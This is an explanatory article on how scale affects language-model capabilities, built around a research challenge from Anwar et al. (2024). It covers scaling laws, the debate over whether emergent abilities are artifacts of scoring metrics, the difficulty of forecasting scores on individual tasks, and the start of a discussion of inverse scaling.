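# How Scale Affects What Language Models Can Do: A Research Challenge Posed by Anwar et al. (2024)

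## What the challenge says, and the scaling laws it starts from

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text and, in doing so, gains other abilities, such as answering questions and writing code. Developers have made these models more capable largely by increasing their scale, meaning the parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), text and computation used in training. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, a research agenda by Anwar, Saparov and colleagues published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in September 2024, lists 18 research problems. One of them, "Effects of Scale on Capabilities Are Not Well-Characterized", is about this practice of increasing scale.

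Developers can calculate in advance how much a larger training run will lower a model's average prediction error, but nobody can reliably predict which abilities the model will gain. Anwar and colleagues see this as a source of risk, because developers can easily improve models by scaling them up without knowing what dangers will follow. Section 2.3 of their paper, which sets out the problem, has five parts. They cover why scaling laws (the formulas that predict average error) hold at all; how scale changes a network's internal representations; whether some abilities lie above a "scale ceiling" and so can't be reached by further scaling; "emergent" abilities, which are absent in smaller models and present in larger ones; and methods for forecasting scores on individual tasks. The section ends with 18 research questions, numbers 23 to 40 on a list of more than 200, each roughly the size of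 a graduate thesis.

### Tokens, loss and compute

A language model handles text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. In pretraining, the first stage of its training, the model processes an enormous body of text and at every position assigns a probability to each token that might come next. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" as an example. The model receives the first three words, and its loss on the next token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to "chocolate". A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, a probability of 0.1 gives 2.30, and a probability of 1 gives zero. The pretraining loss, also called cross-entropy or log-perplexity, is the average of these losses over many tokens, and a lower loss means better predictions.

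Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in the training run. It is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make the prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust that parameter. Training a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens therefore takes about $6 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP.

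A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates loss to these quantities. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), by Lourie, Cho and colleagues, the most widely used form is one that Hoffmann and colleagues popularized in 2022:

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both, because text is partly unpredictable. For example, many words could follow "I really like". The second term is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the extra loss from too little text. Researchers estimate $E$, $A$, $B$, $a$ and $b$ by training many models of different sizes and fitting the curve. If a developer keeps adding text to a model of fixed size, the third term shrinks toward zero and the loss levels off at $E + A/N^{a}$, so developers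 have to increase both parameters and text to keep lowering the loss.

How they should grow follows from the formula. For a given compute budget $C = 6ND$, the loss is lowest where $aA/N^{a} = bB/D^{b}$. At that point both terms shrink in step, and the reducible part of the loss is itself a power law in compute:

$$L - E \propto C^{-\frac{ab}{a+b}}$$

Anwar and colleagues cite small exponents, about 1/20 to 1/10, for language models whose size and data grow together. With an exponent of 0.05, increasing the resource tenfold multiplies the reducible loss by $10^{-0.05} \approx 0.89$, which cuts it by about 11%. With an exponent of 0.1, the same increase cuts it by about 21%. Halving the reducible loss takes about a million times the resource with an exponent of 0.05 and about a thousand times with an exponent of 0.1.

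Neither figure shows which tasks the model can now do. The loss is an average over an enormous number of tokens, and the formula doesn't distinguish between the different ways that average can fall. It might fall by 11% because every guess got slightly better, or because the model became nearly certain about a small class of tokens that a smaller model got wrong, such as the digits in worked sums.

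### Why a power law?

Knowing why loss follows a power law would help researchers judge when it might stop doing so. Anwar and colleagues compare three explanations.

One theory assumes that although text has many measurable features, real examples all lie on or near a surface of much lower dimension, called a data manifold. A network then roughly fills in between known points on this surface, and more parameters allow a finer grid. On a surface of dimension $d$, halving the grid spacing takes $2^{d}$ times as many pieces, so the scaling law's exponent is small when $d$ is large. Sharma and Kaplan (2022) estimated the dimension of some small datasets and found that it predicted how loss fell with model size. The theory also implies that performance on each example should never get worse with scale, but Kaplun and colleagues (2022) found that it sometimes does.

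Another explanation comes from kernel regression, a simpler method that predicts the answer for a new example from its similarity to known ones. The similarity measure can be split into components of decreasing strength, called its spectrum, and the method learns the strongest components first. If their strengths fall off as a power law, so does the remaining error. Extremely wide neural networks behave like kernel regression in a certain mathematical limit, so the result may carry over to them. However, the explanation is weakened by the fact that networks in this limit don't learn new features, as real language models do.

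The long-tail explanation is the most natural for language. It treats text as many separate items to learn, a few common and most rare. Suppose the $k$-th most common item appears with a frequency proportional to $k^{-(1+\alpha)}$. A model that has learned the $n$ most common items still errs on the rest, whose combined frequency shrinks as $n^{-\alpha}$, a power law that falls slowly when $\alpha$ is small. This bears on the agenda's central worry, because the average loss will fall smoothly even if the model learns each item abruptly. At any moment, thousands of these small jumps are happening on different items.

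Bahri and colleagues (2021) connected the geometric explanation with the kernel one, and Anwar and colleagues ask whether a single theory could cover all three. Their larger criticism is that each theory describes only what happens when one resource, data or model size, grows while the other is effectively unlimited. Older learning theory covers the case where the other resource is fixed and small, and typically predicts a much faster approach to a plateau, with an exponent near 1. In practice developers increase data and model size together, which none of the three theories covers. The theories also treat the data as having no hierarchy, although what a model learns early in training helps it learn harder things later. And they assume that the data distribution doesn't change, which is untrue of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and learns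 from its own outputs.

The agenda's section on learned representations notes that most studies of scale measure scores and few examine the inside of the network. Chughtai and colleagues (2023) found that networks with the same design and the same order of training data can still learn different representations, while Vyas and colleagues (2023) argue that language models of different widths learn similar ones. Whether representations change with scale matters for interpretability research because a method that finds a concept in a small model may fail on a large one that encodes the concept differently.

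### The law belongs to a recipe

The constants in the formula apply to one network design, one mixture of text and one set of training procedures, and they change when these do. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues concluded that parameters should grow much faster than data, and developers then trained several large models on too little text. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow at the same rate. Porian and colleagues (2024) traced the disagreement to details such as which parameters each group had counted and how each had tuned its smaller models.

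Tuning matters most. Tuning means choosing hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. Lourie and colleagues fitted scaling laws on models of 4 to 34 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and checked the predictions on models of up to 268 million. When they tried 4 combinations of settings at each scale and kept the best, they saw no scaling law. With 16, they could not estimate one reliably. With 64, a law was visible but extrapolated poorly, and they got an accurate law only with 256. How they counted parameters made little difference.

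The reason is that a good setting is harder to find by chance in a small model. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the settings that Lourie and colleagues sampled came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Four random draws therefore have about a 28% chance of including a near-best setting at the smaller size and about a 73% chance at the larger. With so few draws, small models look worse than they are by erratic amounts, so a curve fitted to their results means little. With 256 draws, finding a near-best setting is almost certain at either size. Some past failures to find a scaling law were failures of tuning, which supports the case for such laws. But Lourie and colleagues also found that small errors compound in extrapolation, even from well-tuned models, so forecasting remains difficult.

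Recipes also improve over time. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models using different combinations of public model recipes and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. At a budget of $10^{19}$ FLOP, six years of improvements in data were worth 12.0 times as much compute, and six years of improvements in models were worth 3.7 times as much. Some improvements help more at larger scales. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses invented numbers to describe a design change that saves 10% of compute at $10^{20}$ FLOP but is worth four times as much compute at $10^{25}$. A developer who tested such a change only on small models might well discard it.

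### The acceleration of 2026

For years the leading companies kept their loss figures private. On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published the company's figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), as a step toward using loss as a common measure in safety standards. Two days later, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyzed them for the evaluation organization METR. The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of training. A fit with two straight segments puts the break in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and then 7.1 times as fast, by about 0.156 a year. This means that the typical probability a new model gives to the correct next token went from rising by about 2% a year to rising by about 17% a year.

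A scaling law with a fixed recipe gives no reason to expect this. If compute grows by the same factor every year, the reducible loss shrinks by the same percentage every year, so the yearly drop should get smaller. If compute had been doubling annually, a fall seven times as steep from the same starting point would need seven doublings a year, a 128-fold increase. Either compute jumped, the recipe changed, or the measurement is flawed.

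The LessWrong user gw argues for a mixture of the first two. *gw's Shortform* (2026) attributes the kink to OpenAI catching up after it had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. OpenAI then applied two years of accumulated research at once and used the compute it had in reserve, on this account. Consistent with this, Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and that the improvement resumed with GPT-5.3. Much of the factor of seven comes from that flat stretch, so a developer that had scaled steadily might show a much smaller factor.

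The measurement is also in doubt. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects an artifact, which Mowshowitz thinks is possible but unlikely, and the sample of code is small. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so an uncorrected change could have hidden some progress in the years when loss looked flat. The models also learned from different data, which is why Patel and Han declined to compare their own models by loss on a fixed text. If a company put more code into its training mixture, its models' loss on code would fall faster than their loss on text in general. The chart also plots loss against date, and Raschka would like to see it plotted against training compute. Without that, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the drop came from scale and how much from the training recipe.

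According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.7, but his forecast includes very little about what those abilities will be. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk whom Mowshowitz quotes, remarked that no one on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

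Loss also leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. Jared Kaplan, first author of the 2020 scaling-law paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer, publishes his company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and says there that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining but does not reflect the effects of reinforcement learning. Those effects can be large. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss, as Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, but their capability scores were 127 and 149. For models with downloadable parameters, Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that capability at a given loss still rises about half as fast as the overall capability of the best such models.

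Loss and capability measures have also diverged in the other direction, since OpenAI's loss shows a break in trend and broad capability indexes do not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR researchers hypothesized on 5 December that models differ in how well they use a long run of output tokens. Pretraining loss measures prediction one token at a time, while a model working on a hard problem may write thousands of tokens before it answers.

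## Whether sudden abilities are an artifact of scoring

Pretraining loss falls smoothly as models grow, but scores on some tests stay near the level of random guessing until training compute passes some threshold, then climb well above that level. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of such cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not have predicted the rise.

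In one case, models had to add and subtract three-digit numbers and multiply two-digit ones. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute, then scores rose sharply at about $2 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, in a model with 13 billion parameters. Another case is Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model and DeepMind's Chinchilla, both trained with less than $10^{24}$ FLOP, did no better than guessing. GPT-3's developers suspected that the network's design or its training objective was the cause. But Google's PaLM beat guessing at about $2.5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP without a major change of design.

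The size at which an ability appears also depends on how the model is trained. On 14 tasks in BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tests, GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters scored near chance, while PaLM with only 62 billion did better, possibly because its training data was better.

Wei and colleagues had already considered whether the scoring rule creates the jump. A test that demands an exact answer gives no credit for a nearly correct one, so it could hide gradual gains. On six emergent BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the models' loss on the correct answers fell even at sizes where the score stayed near chance. Still, they judged scoring to be "at best an incomplete explanation". Scores on three tasks that required written answers jumped even under metrics that give partial credit. Jumps also appeared on multiple-choice tests, where there is no long answer to get partly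 right. On three of those, the average log-probabilities of the right and wrong options moved together at first and separated only around the size where accuracy rose. The falling loss on those tasks therefore did not show that the smaller models were getting better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

### How a scoring rule can produce a jump

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned the scoring explanation into a precise argument. Suppose that a model's loss on each token of an answer falls as a power law in its number of parameters $N$. By the definition of loss, the probability $p$ that the model gives to the correct token is then

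$$p(N) = \exp\left(-\left(\frac{N}{c}\right)^{\alpha}\right), \qquad \alpha < 0,$$

which rises smoothly toward 1 as $N$ grows. Now suppose that the answer has $L$ tokens and the test gives a point only if all of them are right. If errors on different tokens are independent, the chance of a point is $p^{L}$. A more forgiving metric counts the wrong tokens, and their expected number is $L(1-p)$. For an answer of five tokens, the two metrics give very different pictures of the same models:

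| Chance that each token is right | Chance that all five are right | Expected number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.1% | 3.75 |
| 0.5 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 17% | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 0.5 |

If a model's errors on each token of a five-token answer are independent, raising its per-token accuracy from 0.5 to 0.7 and then to 0.9 reduces the expected number of wrong tokens by one at each step. The exact-match score rises by 14 percentage points in the first step and 42 in the second.

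The number of test questions also matters, as the top row shows. At $p = 0.25$ the model gets about one answer in 1,000 right. On a test of 100 questions, it has about a 91% chance of getting none right, in which case a chart will show an ability of zero. Gaps between model sizes make the problem worse. The GPT-3 models that outsiders could query in early 2023 had 0.35, 1.3, 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, and a steep but smooth curve looks like a step between the last two sizes.

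Multiple-choice tests need a different argument because the answer is a single letter. The usual metric gives a point if the model assigns the highest probability to the correct option. On a question with two options, the score stays at zero as that probability rises from 0.40 to 0.49, then becomes one when it passes 0.50. The average score on a test jumps only if many questions cross this threshold at about the same model size.

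Schaeffer and colleagues concede that errors on different tokens aren't independent. In a sum, for example, one missed carry can make several digits wrong. They assume independence anyway because the approximation reproduces the shape of the published curves.

### Testing the argument

Schaeffer et al. (2023) first tested four GPT-3 models on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. Under exact-match scoring, performance jumped with model size when the answer had four or five digits. When they rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens that must be added, deleted or replaced to get the right answer, performance improved smoothly instead. With many more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance on exact match, and accuracy fell with the length of the answer roughly as $p^{L}$ predicts, where $p$ is the probability of getting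 each token right and $L$ is the number of tokens in the answer.

For other model families, Schaeffer and colleagues had to rely on published BIG-Bench results. At most 5 of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics showed signs of emergence. In a list of emergent cases annotated by hand, over 92% fell under two metrics, exact match and the multiple-choice rule. That share depends partly on how many tasks use each metric, so it is weaker evidence than it looks. As a more direct check, the researchers rescored Google's LaMDA models on multiple-choice tasks where the models had shown a jump. The jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared distance between the model's probabilities and the truth. Schaeffer and colleagues also point out that BIG-Bench has so many combinations of task, metric and model family that a few would probably look abrupt by chance.

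Finally, they created jumps on purpose in image models, where nobody had reported any. As small networks that compress and reconstruct photographs grew, their average error fell smoothly. When the researchers counted only the images whose error was below a chosen cutoff, an "ability" to reconstruct images suddenly appeared. Networks that classify handwritten characters showed the same effect when the researchers gave credit only for getting every character in a set right.

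The vision experiments show that scoring alone can produce a jump, and the arithmetic experiment is strong evidence that it did so for GPT-3. Neither covers every reported case, and Schaeffer and colleagues say they don't rule out emergent abilities in language models.

### Is the jump sharp?

The dispute mixes three claims about these jumps: that they are sharp, that they are unpredictable, and that they reflect a change inside the model. Each can be true without the others. For instance, water freezes abruptly but at a predictable temperature.

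How sudden an improvement looks depends on the metric, and sometimes an all-or-nothing metric is the right one. Someone who asks for a sum needs all the digits to be correct. Arora and Goyal (2023) and Okawa and colleagues (2023) arrived at the same multiplication by treating a task as a combination of skills. If a task needs five skills and each works with probability $p$, independently of the others, the task succeeds with probability $p^{5}$, and the table above applies unchanged. Okawa and colleagues call this the multiplicative emergence effect. The individual skills improve gradually, but a computer program with one broken part out of five may be useless, so the sudden gain in working programs is real.

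There is also evidence of abrupt change under continuous metrics. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested them on 12 datasets. When they plotted scores against pretraining loss, models of different sizes fell on the same curve. On eight datasets, scores improved steadily from the start. On the other four (two sets of exam questions and two of mathematical word problems), models stayed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2. That threshold applies only to their tokenizer and training text, because losses aren't directly comparable between models trained on different text.

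Du and colleagues then rescored the two sets of exam questions with continuous metrics. The probability of the correct answer stayed flat until the same threshold. The Brier score did improve earlier, but they explain why this doesn't count as progress. A model that knows nothing and gives each of four options a probability of 0.25 has a Brier score of

$$(1 - 0.25)^2 + 3 \times 0.25^2 = 0.75.$$

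A model that guesses with high confidence gets a worse Brier score than one that guesses with low confidence. Its score can improve to 0.75 merely because its confidence falls, and no model scored better than 0.75 before the threshold. The same effect could account for some of the smooth Brier curves that Schaeffer and colleagues found for LaMDA. The probabilities of the wrong options also matter, not only the probability of the right one, and Schaeffer studied this with other co-authors in 2025.

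In these results, scores began to climb once the loss fell below 2.2, but they rose gradually rather than suddenly. Du and colleagues scored the word problems only by exact match, not with continuous metrics, so the scoring method could still explain that half of the evidence.

Overall scores can also stay flat when gains on some questions cancel out losses on others. Wu and Lo (2025), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, sorted test questions by difficulty. As models grew, performance on the hard questions fell and then rose, while performance on the easy ones rose, fell and then improved steadily. The opposing trends at first offset each other, so the overall score stayed flat until performance was improving on both groups.

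### Could anyone have predicted it?

Schaeffer and colleagues' rescoring suggests a way to forecast jumps. Researchers could track a progress measure, a quantity that changes smoothly while the usual score still shows no improvement. Anwar et al. accept that such measures exist for some abilities but raise two objections. First, a measure found after the jump doesn't make the jump predictable, because a forecaster would have had to know beforehand which measure to track. Second, the measure may not track the ability, as with the Brier score above 0.75, and then a smooth curve is misleading. Forecasting from component skills is similarly difficult, because for many abilities nobody knows the right list of components.

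The best case for prediction comes from keeping the original metric and measuring it more finely. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, had models attempt each question until they got it right, up to 100,000 times, which can reveal success rates near $10^{-5}$. Their forecasting formula follows from the scoring argument. If the loss on each token is a power law, the chance of a fully correct answer is $P = \exp(-kN^{-a})$, and taking logarithms twice gives

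$$\log(-\log P) = \log k - a \log N,$$

a straight line against $\log N$. Hu and colleagues fitted curves of this form to models with 0.03 to 1.5 billion parameters and used them to predict the scores of a model with 2.4 billion. On a programming test they predicted a success rate of 5.987%, and the actual rate was 5.990%. On a task that researchers often cite as emergent, naming a film from a string of emoji, the same method predicted 0.31% against an actual 0.26%. The extrapolation was short, however, to a model only 1.6 times as large as the biggest one in the fit.

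Hu and colleagues also found a limit to the method. On five of eight tasks that require a model to learn an unusual pattern from examples in its prompt, success rates rose faster and faster relative to the straight line. The other three tasks lacked usable data from the smallest models. The researchers proved that multiplying the success rates of separate steps can't explain this acceleration. If each step follows its own straight line, the easy steps improve early and the hardest one then limits the total, so the combined curve slows down relative to the line. Multiplication can still explain why a curve looks steep on an ordinary chart. They suggest that a second, better mechanism takes over as models grow. A curve with two mechanisms fits their data, but each task had only 20 questions, and they call their check of the idea superficial.

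Chance in training is another obstacle. Charts of emergent abilities usually show one training run per model size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained 200 small networks at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. Networks of the same size differed only in their random seed, which sets chance elements such as the starting weights and the order of the data. At many sizes, the results split into two groups, successes and failures. As size increased, the share of successes mostly rose gradually, while the most common result jumped from failure to success. Someone who trained one network per size could see a smooth curve or an abrupt one, depending on the seeds.

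Training a large language model from scratch 80 times would be far too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues approximated it using Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. They reset the final attention layer and the output layer to random values, then trained the whole network further on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. They repeated this with 80 random resets for each mixture. With 5% exam questions, most copies of the 0.5-billion-parameter model scored near zero. With 10%, the copies split into a group near zero and a group at 25% or more, and above 20%, every copy scored around or above chance. All copies of the larger 1.5-billion-parameter model reached about chance or better with the 10% mixture.

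The split at 10% also appeared in the models' loss on the exam, a continuous metric, and was statistically significant ($p < 0.001$). Their loss on the general training text showed no split. The split in exam loss is good evidence against the view that continuous metrics always smooth out a jump. It is weaker evidence about advanced abilities, because random guessing on MMLU scores 25% and most of the better group scored close to that. The main difference between the groups was therefore whether a model had learned to reply with a valid option. The models were also small, and the copies shared most of what they had learned before because only their upper layers were reinitialized.

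It is unclear how common such splits are in ordinary pretraining. Van der Wal and colleagues (2025) compared full training runs with different seeds and found that abilities generally appeared at similar stages, although a few runs differed substantially. If splits are common for some ability, a forecast for a single large run has to be a probability, and estimating it would take many runs of smaller models.

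### Does something change inside the model?

A sudden jump in a score doesn't prove that the network itself changed abruptly. The clearest demonstration is grokking, in which a small network memorizes its training examples and then, much later, suddenly starts to solve new ones. Nanda and colleagues (2023) worked out the mechanism one such network had learned for modular arithmetic (addition that wraps around, as on a clock). They then looked at earlier stages of training and saw that this mechanism had developed gradually while the score on new examples was still near chance. They could measure this progress only because they already knew the finished mechanism.

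In other cases the internal change is fairly abrupt. Olsson and colleagues (2022) studied induction heads, parts of a network that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. In their models, induction heads formed between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, just as the models became much better at using earlier text. To test whether one caused the other, they changed the network's design so that induction heads could form in a single layer. One-layer networks then showed the same improvement, which they otherwise never did. However, these changes happened during the training of individual models, and a jump between models of different sizes may have a different cause.

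Muşat (2024), in *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers*, gives a theoretical argument about size itself. The paper considers problems such as "a = 3. b = a. c = b. c = ?", where the model must follow a chain of references. Under simplified assumptions about how information moves through a transformer, the standard design for language models, each layer can at most triple the number of linked items gathered in one place. A chain of $D$ steps therefore needs at least $\log_3(2D)$ layers, which means three layers for five steps. In small trained networks, later steps in a chain did require more layers, even though the metric was a continuous error.

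Muşat calls this a very strong counterargument to the mirage claim. It does show that a network can be too shallow to have an ability, whatever the metric. Similarly, in Zhao and colleagues' addition experiment, no network succeeded until it had three layers or two attention heads per layer. But these minimums are tiny, and most runs in that experiment still failed just above them. Such minimums can't explain why GPT-3 needed 13 billion parameters for arithmetic.

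*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a large survey of research on the insides of neural networks, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases of emergence but not others. It leaves open which jumps in behavior reflect a real change in a model's internal mechanisms.

### The missing definition

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "emergence." Anwar et al. (2024) criticize both sides for not defining it precisely and for using it differently from other fields. Physicists often tie emergence to phase transitions, which are formal discontinuities between states with different laws, such as liquid and gas. Anwar et al. warn that this standard may be too strict for language models. Larger models can learn a task from examples in the prompt, which looks like a new kind of ability whether or not it meets the physicists' standard. Anwar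 et al. call for a formal definition that helps with prediction, and for agreement on what evidence would establish that an ability is emergent, since an abrupt-looking curve is probably not enough.

Du and colleagues propose replacing model size with loss in the definition, so that an ability is emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. This covers a small model that acquires the ability through longer training. It gives little help with forecasting, though. Even if someone knew the threshold loss $\eta$ in advance, the scaling law for a fixed amount of text would put the required size at

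$$N = N_0\,(\eta - E)^{-1/a},$$

where $N_0$ is a constant, $E$ is the loss that no model can remove and $a$ is the law's exponent. With an exponent of 0.1, an estimate of $\eta - E$ that is 10% too low makes the predicted size almost three times too large.

Hu and colleagues define accelerated emergence as a success rate that grows faster than their straight-line formula predicts. Researchers can test for this with small models, and the definition separates a steep rise that the formula predicts from one that it doesn't. However, the method works only for tasks where guessing almost never succeeds. On a multiple-choice test, lucky guesses hide the tiny success rates that researchers need to measure, so the definition can't yet settle the cases that Wei and colleagues thought the scoring argument left unexplained.

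## Why the score on a given task is hard to predict and can fall with size

A multiple-choice score depends on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong answers as well as to the right one. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, identified this as a major reason such scores are harder to predict than pretraining loss. They tested five families of public models of up to 13 billion parameters on twelve benchmarks (standard sets of test questions).

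### From a probability to a score

Calculating a score starts with the log-likelihood of the right answer, which is the model's loss on that answer with the sign reversed. Exponentiating it gives the answer's probability, which is usually small because the model could continue the text in many ways that aren't among the options. The next step therefore divides this probability by the combined probability of all the options, which gives the right answer's share. The model gets the point if no other option has a larger share.

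For each question, the researchers measured how strongly the result of each step correlated with training compute across the models in a family. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the correlation for the log-likelihood of the right answer was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. Converting the log-likelihood to a probability keeps the models in the same order, so the rank correlation didn't change. Once the calculation included the wrong options, the correlation stayed above 0.75 for only about 40% of the questions. Converting the result to accuracy, the last step, weakened the correlations further. The other benchmarks showed similar patterns.

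An invented question with two options shows how this happens. A smaller model gives the right option a probability of 0.02 and the wrong one 0.01. A larger model gives the right option 0.04 and the wrong one 0.05.

| Quantity | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on the right answer | 3.91 | 3.22 |
| Probability of the right answer | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Right answer's share of the two options | 0.67 | 0.44 |
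| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.22 | 0.62 |
| Points | 1 | 0 |

The larger model gives the correct answer twice the probability that the smaller model did, but it now answers wrongly. Its Brier score is also worse, even though the 2023 paper on scoring used this continuous metric to smooth out jumps. The Brier score is calculated from each option's share of the probability, so it can't recover the information lost by including the wrong options. On ARC-Challenge, it correlated with compute about as weakly as the shares did.

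Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of right and wrong options usually rise together as compute grows, perhaps because a larger model learns what kind of answer fits a question before it learns which answer is true. But for a given probability of the right answer, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude. To predict the score, a forecaster would have to predict the probability of each wrong option on each question, and they leave open whether that is possible.

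### How many tests improve smoothly?

Answers to individual questions can flip between right and wrong while the average over a whole test rises steadily. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) checked how often whole-test scores change predictably by reexamining 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues. Only 18 tasks (39%) had scores that followed a simple curve as the loss on a sample of text fell. On the other 28, scores fell, changed direction, jumped, showed no trend or were too noisy to extrapolate.

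The choice of text for measuring loss could also reverse a comparison between models. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on C4, a collection of web pages, with models trained on RedPajama, a broader mixture. At a given loss on C4, the RedPajama models scored better on CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation. At a given loss on computer code, the C4 models scored better. Switching the text changed the models' measured losses but not their CoQA scores.

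Details of the test matter too. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, one research project's models improved and then got worse as they grew, while another's improved smoothly. The projects used different network designs and question formats, and one offered fewer answer choices.

Lourie and colleagues calculated the 39% figure from one collection of tasks and models, and they counted a task as irregular even if its scores followed a predictable curve of a different shape. The figure is therefore not a general estimate of how many abilities are predictable. They also acknowledge that the two projects they used may share hidden biases, and that better measurement methods may remove some of the irregularities.

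Controlled experiments give a more favorable picture. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained models of up to 17 billion parameters at Apple, with one design and one data mixture. They kept the number of training tokens at 20 per parameter and fitted the scores on 12 benchmarks with

$$-\log Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}},$$

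where $C$ is training compute, $A$ and $\alpha$ are constants for each benchmark, and $Q$ is accuracy, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that guessing scores zero. This is the form that Hu and colleagues used for emergent abilities, with compute in place of parameters. If $\alpha$ is 0.3, ten times as much compute halves $-\log Q$, which is the same as taking the square root of $Q$. Accuracy then goes from 10% to 32%, 56% and 75% with each tenfold increase, a curve that first steepens and then flattens.

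Krajewski and colleagues fitted the formula to runs of up to $6 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP and predicted the scores of runs up to 6.7 times larger. The average error was about 2 percentage points. The largest error was 5.6 points, on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. The error on ARC-Challenge was only 0.7 points, although results on many of its questions correlate poorly with compute, so a test's average score can evidently be predictable even when results on many of its questions are not.

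Predicting accuracy directly from compute also worked better than first predicting the loss on the right answer and then converting it to accuracy. The two-step forecasts had about three times the error, because mistakes in the first step carried over into the second.

These results are compatible with the 39%. Krajewski and colleagues left out runs that scored less than 5 points above chance, so their formula describes how an ability grows after it has appeared. Their curves also come from a single data mixture. When they trained models only on C4, scores on mathematics and code stayed at chance.

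Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) also found, in *LLMs on the Line*, that training data was the decisive factor. They compared more than 6,000 checkpoints, or saved stages of training, and plotted each one's loss on general text against its loss on the right answers to test questions. Changing the training data moved the curve substantially, while changing the model's size made almost no difference. Replacing a transformer with Mamba, a very different network design, also had little effect.

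Two Llama models, each with 417 million parameters, show the effect of training data. Both had an average loss of 3.58 across five collections of general text. The one trained on FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational web pages, had an average loss of 4.04 on the test answers, while the one trained on C4 had 4.78. A safety standard that used only loss on general text would rate the two models the same.

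Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that models trained on the same data to the same loss will perform about equally on tests. But they measured performance by the loss on the right answer, which doesn't take the wrong options into account. Their Mamba models never beat chance on ARC-Challenge, even though the models' loss on the right answers closely followed the fitted curve. Equal training loss is therefore good evidence that two models will do equally well on this measure, but weaker evidence that they will be equally accurate.

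### When larger models do worse

On some tasks, scores fall because a model has become better at predicting text. This is called inverse scaling. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) collected examples for *Inverse Scaling* through a public contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize. The contest drew 99 entries, 11 of which won third prizes. The organizers awarded no higher prize because no entry demonstrated serious real-world consequences convincingly enough.

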